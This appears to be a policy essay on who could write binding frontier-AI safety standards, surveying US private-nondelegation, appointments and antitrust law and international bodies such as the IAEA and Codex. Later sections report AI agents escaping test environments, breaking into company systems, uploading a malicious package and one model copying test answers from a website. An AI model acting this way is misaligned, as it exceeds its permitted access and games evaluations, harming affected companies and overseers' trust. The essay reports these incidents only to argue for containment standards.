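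The model for such a body is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards, and for about 25 years it was, in Gadinis's word, a "club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of public authorities that includes the SEC and the European Commission has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards.

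The obvious objection is that the board's members would be unelected. They would be making a choice for the whole country when they decided how much a model may help a would-be bioterrorist, and voters who disliked that choice couldn't remove them. Secrecy would make this worse. Tech Policy Press criticises the White House's classified testing because outsiders can't contest decisions they can't see. A private board that kept its evidence secret would deserve the same criticism, and freedom-of-information law wouldn't apply to it.

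Accounting boards have also changed rules under political pressure. In October 2008, European leaders threatened to override one of the London board's standards, and the board changed it without its usual public consultation so that banks could avoid reporting some of their losses. Six months later, Congress pushed FASB into changing its rules. Gadinis's preferred design has been stronger since then, but it has not faced another crisis on that scale.

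Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* suggests protecting the facts from politics instead of trying to protect political decisions from it. Under this approach, an independent board would decide how to run the biological test and publish the result, while elected officials would decide how much risk is too much. This answers most of the democratic objection and leaves the board with the work that a president has the least justification for changing.

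The board would still need an agency to recognise its tests, and the president would control that agency. A president who disliked a result could have the agency withdraw recognition, but it would have to do so publicly, which is harder than pressing an official in private. The president could also have the agency veto every independent-minded nominee to the board. The charter should therefore let a nominee take the seat after, say, 60 days unless the agency gives written reasons for refusing.

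## Can a private body lawfully make binding rules in the United States?

Federal courts largely agree that a private body can write binding rules as long as a government agency controls them, but they disagree about how much investigating and punishing the body can do. In August 2026, the Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to settle that question in a case about horse racing.

Courts decide these cases under the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving governing power to private parties unless a public authority stays in control. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to carry them out. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would be using some of that power, even if it were chartered as a private body.

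### From coal to phone bills

*Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) concerned a law that let coal producers and miners set maximum working hours for their whole industry. Once the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on hours with representatives of more than half the miners, every other mine had to comply. The Supreme Court struck the law down. It objected particularly to giving such power to private people whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they would regulate.

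Under a later law, boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission, which set the prices.

The Court used much the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private non-profit helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. It makes the financial forecasts that the FCC uses to calculate what each phone company must pay. The Court accepted this because the FCC appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget and can revise the forecasts before they take effect. The non-profit also made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". An AI body couldn't rely on that last point, because designing the biological test takes a lot of judgement.

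### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress put a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of rules on doping and track safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress copied much of the SEC's relationship with FINRA but left out the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules. The FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's choice.

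The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held the law unconstitutional in 2022 for this reason. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law have accepted the Authority's rulemaking, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an overview by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

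The courts differ on enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, fine people and sue them, all without asking the FTC. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that this is unconstitutional. It had reached the same result in 2024, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

Writing for the court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) imagines a city that lets a group of car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and ticket them. The mayor might cancel a ticket later, but the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law. The opinion also describes a real case in which investigators searched a vet's trailer and found two buckets of a substance banned two weeks earlier. The Authority fined the vet $5,000 and barred them from practice for 14 months, and the FTC declined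 to review the case.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three nearby states, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. The court found the Authority "subordinate to" the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The FTC can rewrite the Authority's rules on searches and subpoenas and decide any penalty case afresh.

The Justice Department agrees with the Sixth Circuit. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The Authority watches a video of the race and imposes a penalty, but the FTC can then watch the same video and make its own decision. The department argues that, in practice, the Authority has only made a recommendation.

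That works for a video, but nobody can undo a search of a barn. Still, the Sixth Circuit has an advantage, because anyone who challenges a whole law, rather than one use of it, must show that no use of it would be valid. The Fifth Circuit replies that Congress gave the Authority these powers by statute, so the FTC can't take them back by rule.

The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, and the Authority still operates in most of that court's territory. In August the government and the Authority each asked the Supreme Court to hear the Fifth Circuit case. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit had filed their own petition in May. The Eighth Circuit, which upheld the enforcement powers in 2024, also has to reconsider its decision and had not ruled again by July.

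### Alpine and the timing of penalties

FINRA ordered Alpine Securities, a brokerage, to stop breaking FINRA rules on fees and customers' property. It later decided that Alpine had disobeyed the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, let the proceeding continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed FINRA's decision.

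Most brokerages can't operate outside FINRA, so Alpine might have gone out of business before the SEC reviewed its case. The ruling was preliminary, and the judges decided only that Alpine was likely to win on this point. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2025.

FINRA had warned that Alpine's theory "threatens to cripple" dozens of other self-regulatory organisations, according to Bloomberg Law's *FINRA Defends Self-Regulatory Model as Dating to Founding of US* (2023). The D.C. Circuit's ruling was much narrower.

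*Between Contract and Command*, a law review article by López-Bermúdez, defends most of FINRA's discipline on the ground that brokerages agree to its rules when they join, but argues that the SEC or a court should be able to decide afresh on penalties as severe as expulsion. The argument from consent would be weaker for an AI developer that had to join a body to release its models.

### What the cases require of an AI body

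Together, the decisions suggest four rules for anyone drafting a law:

- An agency should approve each of the body's rules before it takes effect.
- The agency should be able to reject or change a rule because it disagrees with the policy, even if the rule is lawful.
- The agency should review any serious penalty before it takes effect.
- The law itself should let the agency investigate companies, take them to court and overrule the body's enforcement decisions.

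Only the Fifth Circuit requires something like the last of these, but a national AI law would have to survive review there too. The court contrasted the Authority with FINRA because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, withdraw FINRA's powers and remove its directors for good cause. The court expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional.

NERC seems to follow the second rule even though FERC can't rewrite a grid standard, because FERC can reject one that it thinks is against the public interest. The FTC couldn't do that with the horseshoe rule.

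Quarterly updates to the biological test are harder to fit within the doctrine. Thomas reads it as prohibiting any rule from taking effect without government approval, which would rule out letting new tests take effect on filing, as FINRA's minor rule changes do. It would be safer for the agency to approve the method for updating the test, rather than each update, especially if the method left the body little discretion.

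The doctrine poses little risk to a purely voluntary body. A company expelled from the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could still release its models. According to the Cato Institute, the doctrine becomes a problem when a private body has powers such as compelling evidence, imposing fines or blocking a release. A regulator could also lawfully adopt the Standards Authority's biological test, because the regulator would be making that decision.

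**A supervised industry body** would run into legal trouble if a failed test automatically kept a model off the market, as Hassabis eventually wants. For a small developer with one product, that could be as serious as expulsion was for Alpine. But Alpine stood to lose an existing business, and a court might tolerate a short delay before a new release. The Cato Institute suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review and perhaps letting a company release the model with interim safeguards while it appeals.

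Thomas would leave suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor, which fits the cases well. But the industry body could still order extra testing, and three months of it might cost a developer more than a fine. The law should therefore require early review based on a penalty's effect on the company, not its name.

**Licensed verifiers** are probably the easiest compulsory design to defend legally. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier reports on a model and makes recommendations, but only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend it. The legal risk would grow if a later regulation barred any model that lacked a verifier's approval and gave the developer no appeal to the government. California's laws on auditors raise a separate question because the federal doctrine limits Congress, while each state has its own constitution.

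Bodies run by competitors also face a due-process objection that goes back to *Carter Coal*. The Fifth Circuit rejected that objection to the horse racing Authority, partly because the law bars people with a financial interest in the regulated horses from the Authority's board. An AI board that included serving executives from OpenAI or Google would be harder to defend.

### Who appoints and removes the board?

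The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires federal officers to be appointed by the president, a court or the head of a department, and the most senior also need Senate confirmation. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA is unconstitutional because nobody there who enforces federal law was appointed this way, and that a similar regulator for AI would have the same defect. The foundation has also made this argument in court, in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

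The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* takes a similar view of the horse-racing Authority. It argues that people who issue binding federal rules are officers, regardless of what Congress calls their employer.

The Fifth Circuit disagreed, relying on a 1995 Supreme Court decision about the railway company Amtrak. Under that decision, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by a special law, for public purposes, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the horse-racing law, and it chooses its own directors. Duncan adds that the government can't use a private body to escape the Appointments Clause, because the nondelegation doctrine would still require an agency to supervise it.

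The PCAOB, by contrast, counts as part of the government because the SEC appoints its whole board. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated it that way and struck down a rule that protected board members from dismissal without good cause.

An AI law would therefore involve a trade-off in how board members are chosen. If the government appointed them, the worry about private power would mostly disappear, but the president could have them dismissed through the agency. Members would be safer from the president if the board chose them itself, as Thomas prefers, but the body would then need close supervision.

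Thomas would let the supervisor veto candidates, which probably wouldn't make the body part of the government. Thomas would also let only the board remove a member, which is a legal risk. The SEC can remove FINRA's directors, and the lack of a similar power for the government supervisor in horse racing was one of the problems the Fifth Circuit found there.

Congress could instead put an independent commission in charge, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can usually dismiss commissioners at will. The Federal Reserve seems to be an exception. Trump lost the case over his attempt to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors (Sherman and Whitehurst, 2026, *Takeaways from Supreme Court term*). In 2025 the Court had linked the Fed's special position to the history of the early national banks, a history that a new AI commission would not share.

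### When do shared standards break antitrust law?

Antitrust law is the bigger problem for a voluntary body, because competitors would be making agreements without a regulator. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and a company harmed by one can sue for three times its losses. Courts usually accept technical standards, which help buyers compare products, but two Supreme Court cases show how a standards body can face antitrust liability.

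In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for a scheme it hadn't approved, because the two men behind it had appeared to act on its behalf. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive of the market leader was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the boiler code covering such devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for someone to send ASME a question, and the chairman drafted a reply suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The market leader's salespeople then showed the reply to customers.

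In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association voted on whether to allow plastic conduit for wiring in its electrical code, which many states and cities turned into law. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Companies may normally lobby lawmakers together without breaking antitrust law, but the Supreme Court held that this protection didn't cover packing a private association's meeting, even when the association's code was likely to become law.

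AI companies could make similar mistakes. An OpenAI employee on a test committee might interpret a standard so that only a competitor's model fails, or the founding members might outvote everyone else to pass a rule that makes releasing downloadable models impractical. The chief executive of Cohere has already accused the largest labs of forming a cartel, so a lawsuit is plausible.

A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection in antitrust suits. If they notify the government of their work, they are liable only for ordinary damages, and courts must consider a standard's benefits as well as its harm to competition. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part. It also covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures like those in OMB's Circular A-119, and a body run by three developers would probably not qualify.

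The risk also depends on what the companies agree to. A shared method for running the biological test, which each company could use as it liked, would be fairly safe. A promise not to release any model that exceeds a set limit is riskier because it keeps products off the market, though the companies could point to a specific danger to justify it.

An agreement to delay every new model for three months would carry the most antitrust risk, because it looks like competitors cutting output together. The companies would argue that racing makes AI unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers, who had banned competitive bidding because they thought low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. A company can still slow down by itself, and all of them can ask the government to order a pause.

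Supervision by an agency can also help protect a private body from antitrust suits. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a dealer bring an antitrust suit against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members, without explanation, to cut off the dealer's private phone lines. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's order. In 1975 the Court rejected an antitrust suit over the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did supervise those. Congress could also write an explicit exemption for safety coordination, as Thomas proposes.

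### Could an executive order put an AI body under the SEC?

An executive order alone could not make an AI body's rules binding on unwilling companies. The SEC's power over FINRA comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which covers associations of brokers and dealers, and AI developers are neither. The president can't give an agency powers that Congress hasn't granted it, so the SEC would have no authority to approve an AI body's rules or hear appeals from a company that failed the biological test.

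Kahn's statement that only the SEC has explicit legal authority over self-regulatory organisations is wrong. FERC has such authority over NERC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission has it over the National Futures Association under the Commodity Exchange Act, and the FTC has it over the horse-racing Authority under the 2020 law. None of these laws covers AI either. Congress would have to pass a new law whichever agency it chose, so the SEC has no legal advantage.

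An order could still set up a voluntary agreement. Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor one among AI developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims over what they did under it. The government used this power in 2020 for companies supplying medical equipment during the pandemic. The agreement has to serve national defence, and the Attorney General has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would work. It might cover a shared test for biological weapons, or even a short slowdown in development, but a developer could still refuse to join.

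## Who could write AI standards that many countries accept?

A US law that the Supreme Court upholds still doesn't bind an AI developer in Beijing or Paris. Nuclear power and food raised the same problem decades ago, and both now have international standards that most countries use in some form. The bodies that write these standards can't order governments to follow them, so they need other ways to get countries to comply.

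### How the IAEA writes a safety standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation of about 180 states, is famous for its inspectors, who check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. This work, which the agency calls "safeguards", rests on binding agreements. The agency also writes safety standards on subjects from reactor design to the transport of radioactive waste, and these are mostly voluntary.

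Much of the science comes from outside the agency. UNSCEAR, a United Nations committee of scientists, estimates how much harm radiation does. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent charity, draws on such estimates to recommend dose limits. The IAEA then takes a new standard through these steps:

1. Agency staff write a short proposal explaining what the standard would cover and why anyone needs it. The relevant expert committees and the Commission on Safety Standards must approve the proposal.
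2. Staff and outside experts write a draft, and the committees review it. Governments nominate the committees' members, many of whom work for national regulators.
3. Every member state gets 120 days to comment.
4. Staff revise the draft, and the committees approve it.
5. The Commission on Safety Standards endorses it. The agency's director general chooses the commission's members, who are senior government officials.
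6. The Board of Governors, on which 35 countries sit, approves the main standards, including those that say what operators "shall" do. The director general can issue the more detailed guides without a board vote.

This takes years. The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, and the board approved the resulting changes to its main requirements in March 2015.

The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and the projects it assists, but otherwise each state can adopt, change or ignore them. The agency's limit for radiation workers is an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. The United States, which has a seat on the board, allows 50 every year, so an American worker could lawfully receive 250 millisieverts in five years, compared with 100 under the IAEA limit.

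States do face some pressure. Under a 1994 convention, countries with nuclear plants report on the plants' safety and answer one another's questions. The IAEA also sends review teams to governments that invite them.

UNSCEAR can publish an unwelcome estimate without asking the board, which keeps the basic science fairly separate from politics. The separation is weaker during drafting, because many experts on the committees work for the governments that will later decide whether to adopt the standard.

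### How Codex sets a food limit

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards, and nearly every country belongs to it. Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), created it in the early 1960s. Its work on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs leaner, shows how Codex separates science from politics more sharply than the IAEA does.

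FAO and WHO choose the scientists who assess additives and animal drugs, and these scientists don't represent their governments. They usually find the highest dose that caused no harm in animals and divide it by 100 to get a safe daily intake for people. For ractopamine, they used a small human study and set the safe daily intake at one microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. They recommended a limit of 10 micrograms per kilogram of pork muscle, so 300 grams of pork at the limit would contain three micrograms.

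Only governments, not the scientists' panel, can adopt that limit, and they do so through an eight-step procedure. The commission agrees to start work, its secretariat arranges a draft, governments comment, a committee of governments revises the text, and the commission gives it preliminary approval. Another round of comments and revision follows before final adoption, although the commission can skip that round when countries agree.

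After years of deadlock over ractopamine, the commission adopted the limit in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67. The European Union and China were among the opponents. Some of their objections were political, but one was scientific. The EU's food safety authority had found that the human study, which had six volunteers, was too small to support a safe daily intake. A biological test with 20 novices would be open to the same objection about sample size.

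Codex standards are voluntary too, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) gives countries a reason to follow them. Under a 1995 agreement, a food rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful under WTO rules. A country that wants a stricter rule has to justify it scientifically. The EU failed to do this for its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle and lost a case in 1998. The United States then put punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year, but the EU kept the ban.

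So under trade law, a country that ignored Codex risked trade penalties, but a rich importer could choose to accept them. The threat is weaker today because the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore usually block the ruling by appealing.

For the biological test, a panel like the food scientists' could report how much a model helps novices and let governments decide whether that is too much. But ractopamine doesn't change, while a new model can make an assessment of the old one irrelevant within months. An international panel would therefore do better to assess the test method and leave individual models to national testers.

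### What AI has so far

The closest thing AI has to the IAEA's expert committees is a network of government institutes that test models, including CAISI and its British counterpart. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU taking part, and was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

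The network's most useful work is probably its joint testing. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model's academic knowledge, tendency to invent facts and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A larger group ran a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Members can use what they learn to align their methods. But China isn't a member, the network has no procedure for adopting a standard, and no country has to follow its findings.

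The institutes also depend on their own governments and on Washington. On 11 October 2026, the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American companies from giving the British institute early access to their models, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. An international testing system that relies on such access isn't very secure, because one government can block it.

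The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, reports evidence but doesn't write standards. Its first thematic brief, on 21 September 2026, examined the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the panel found that safeguards weren't keeping up with AI's abilities, but it didn't predict a severe loss of control. It advised developers to use several layers of protection, as aviation and nuclear power do. These would include limiting agents' tools, recording what they do and having a way to cut them off.

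That advice goes a little beyond reporting evidence, but someone else would have to turn it into a standard, for example by specifying which tools to limit and how quickly the cut-off must work.

| Job | Radiation | Food | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | UNSCEAR | Scientists chosen by FAO and WHO | The UN panel and national institutes |
| Draft the standard | IAEA staff and expert committees | Committees of governments | No global body for frontier tests; ISO's committee writes more general standards |
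| Adopt it | The IAEA's board, for the main standards | The Codex Commission | Nobody |
| Give states a reason to follow it | Reviews by other states, and IAEA assistance | WTO rules | Very little |

### What people proposed in 2026

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led the most ambitious call by governments. On 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day, the list had grown to 21 countries and the EU, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

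The statement makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

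Støre compared the institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Stubb also prefers that model but left the form open because some people distrust the UN (InfoCom, *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, 2026). The statement creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

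OpenAI published a rather different plan the same day, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, in which it asks the United States to lead work on global technical standards. CAISI and national industry bodies would run the standard-setting, building on the existing institutes. The standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", as quoted in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Each government would decide whether to put the standards into its own law.

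OpenAI is particularly concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. Standards could cover how to measure AI's share of a company's research, which automated research should trigger an immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents. The plan resembles the IAEA's voluntary safety standards, but it has no equivalent of the Board of Governors, where many countries together approve the text. It also conflicts with the leaders' statement, in which they call for mandatory testing before deployment.

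The scientists' open letter of 13 October is narrower. About 400 people from 34 countries signed it at first, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and six days later it had 499 signatories. The signatories want an international body to write standards for containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious failures that would eventually become public. In the meantime, they say, organisations should disconnect such models from the internet by default.

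The letter came after several AI models escaped their test environments. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies because a testing partner had accidentally left an environment online. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious software package that reached 15 systems. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the limits of another test environment and copied the answers from a public website, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

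The scientists themselves called some of this "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the call, and argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. Safety standards are good at preventing engineering failures, so his diagnosis helps the case for this body.

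*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest plan for an IAEA-like body. It proposes an agency that would develop standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. The agency would grow out of the institute network. The institutes would test models and share their methods, and governments would agree on common rules at international summits. Monitoring would start with easy checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspections of data centres would come last.

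Belfield's proposal would also give countries a strong reason to join, because only states whose domestic rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. Trade rules also give countries a reason to follow Codex standards, but losing access to these chips would be a much harsher penalty.

A common objection to an IAEA for AI is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers, and that governments can monitor both. But Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

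The IAEA's safety standards are distinct from its weapons inspections, though the paper treats them as nearly the same thing. Its inspectors look for missing nuclear material, while its safety teams come by invitation. The agency published its first safety standard in 1958, three years before it had a safeguards system. An AI body could likewise start writing standards long before any government agreed to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

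### Would the United States and China both take part?

The American government has been hostile to most international AI bodies. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it complained that many such efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or "been influenced by Chinese companies", according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

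The US and Chinese governments are still talking. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026). The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) argues that reducing risks for each other is a pragmatic place for the great powers to start.

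Experts on both sides also want some of the same things. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report led by one person in Beijing and one in Cambridge, calls for comparable evaluations, verification of safety commitments and coordinated incident reporting. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. The report doesn't represent any government's position, so it is better evidence of technical agreement than of what Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would sign.

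Containment looks like the most promising subject. Neither country gains when its own companies' models escape from tests, and telling a rival how to isolate a test computer gives away little. Standards for measuring automated AI research would be much harder to agree on, because the measurements would reveal how fast each side was progressing. Anthropic already redacts some of that information from METR's published reviews and is unlikely to be more willing to share it with the Chinese government.

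Belfield's chip agreement would make the rivalry worse at first. It builds on American export controls, and China would have little reason to trust an agency whose main penalty was a ban that Washington had already used against it. A country that could make enough of its own chips would also lose less by staying out.

The IAEA began during the Cold War, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as founding members. That is encouraging, although the two countries shared a strong interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else.

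### How much would countries have to reveal?

An international body couldn't share the biological test's tasks with 180 governments. It could publish only the method, and each national institute could keep its own tasks secret.

That makes results harder to compare, because one institute's tasks may be easier than another's. The institutes could deal with this by all testing the same older model first. Suppose the British institute found that the old model raised novices' success by 10 percentage points, and the Japanese institute found 18. If a new model then raised it by 15 points in Britain and 20 in Japan, both institutes would have found it more dangerous than the old one, without seeing each other's tasks. Each trial would need enough novices to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

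Food safety offers a partial precedent, because the scientists who advise Codex often rely on unpublished company studies. Outsiders can read the scientists' published evaluations but can't check all the data behind them. An AI panel would face the same criticism, and its evidence would often be more dangerous to release.

Incident reports are easier to handle. A developer could report an incident to the body at once, and the body could publish the details after everyone had fixed the weakness. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the October letter, compares this to the way airlines learn from one another's accidents. He adds that countries can share such reports without adopting a single set of regulations, according to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026).

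Few countries are ready to contribute much to AI standards yet. In the World Internet Conference report's assessment of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

### Would other countries trust an American body?

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning might have good tests before any international body does. Other governments could adopt its tests, as they adopt many American engineering standards. But a regulator in Nairobi or New Delhi would have to accept that three American companies had paid for the tests, helped write them and would benefit if their own models passed.

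OpenAI partly answers this question in its global plan, which calls for standards that don't favour any company or country and for developers of open models, academics and independent experts to have a say in them. The company's case for American leadership is less reassuring. It argues that acting now will determine whether the United States "shapes the global AI framework", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*. In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, OpenAI hopes that US standards can become "a model for democracies around the world". This may persuade Washington, but China and several signatories of the September statement aren't democracies.

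American funding doesn't by itself disqualify a standards body. The US government has long paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, but a formula sets each member's share, and the US doesn't choose which standards its money supports. AI companies could fund an international body indirectly by paying a levy to their governments, which would then pay the body by a similar formula.

Companies could still take part in an AI standards body that didn't accept their money. A British campaign group studied Codex meetings held around 1990 and found that about a quarter of participants came from industry and only about 1% from public-interest groups. Many of the company representatives sat in national delegations. An AI body would need participants to disclose their employers, as critics of the EU's committee want. It could also help poorer countries pay to attend, as a Codex trust fund does.

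There is also a legal reason to let every country join. Outside food safety, another WTO agreement requires countries to base their technical rules for products on relevant international standards. In 2012 the WTO's appeals body ruled that a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna was not an international standard, because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. The Standards Authority would probably fail that test, and the institute network might too. The agreement applies to goods and not to services, so it may not cover a model that people use over the internet. Where it does apply, it would require countries to base their rules on an AI standard only if China could join the body that wrote it.

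The strongest practical objection is delay. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, warns in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. It wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws now, with prison terms for executives if necessary. The four years the IAEA took after Fukushima suggest that the group is right about the timing. But governments can enforce the laws they have while the institutes draft a containment standard together. The standard wouldn't need a treaty, so national regulators could start using it as soon as they thought it was good enough.
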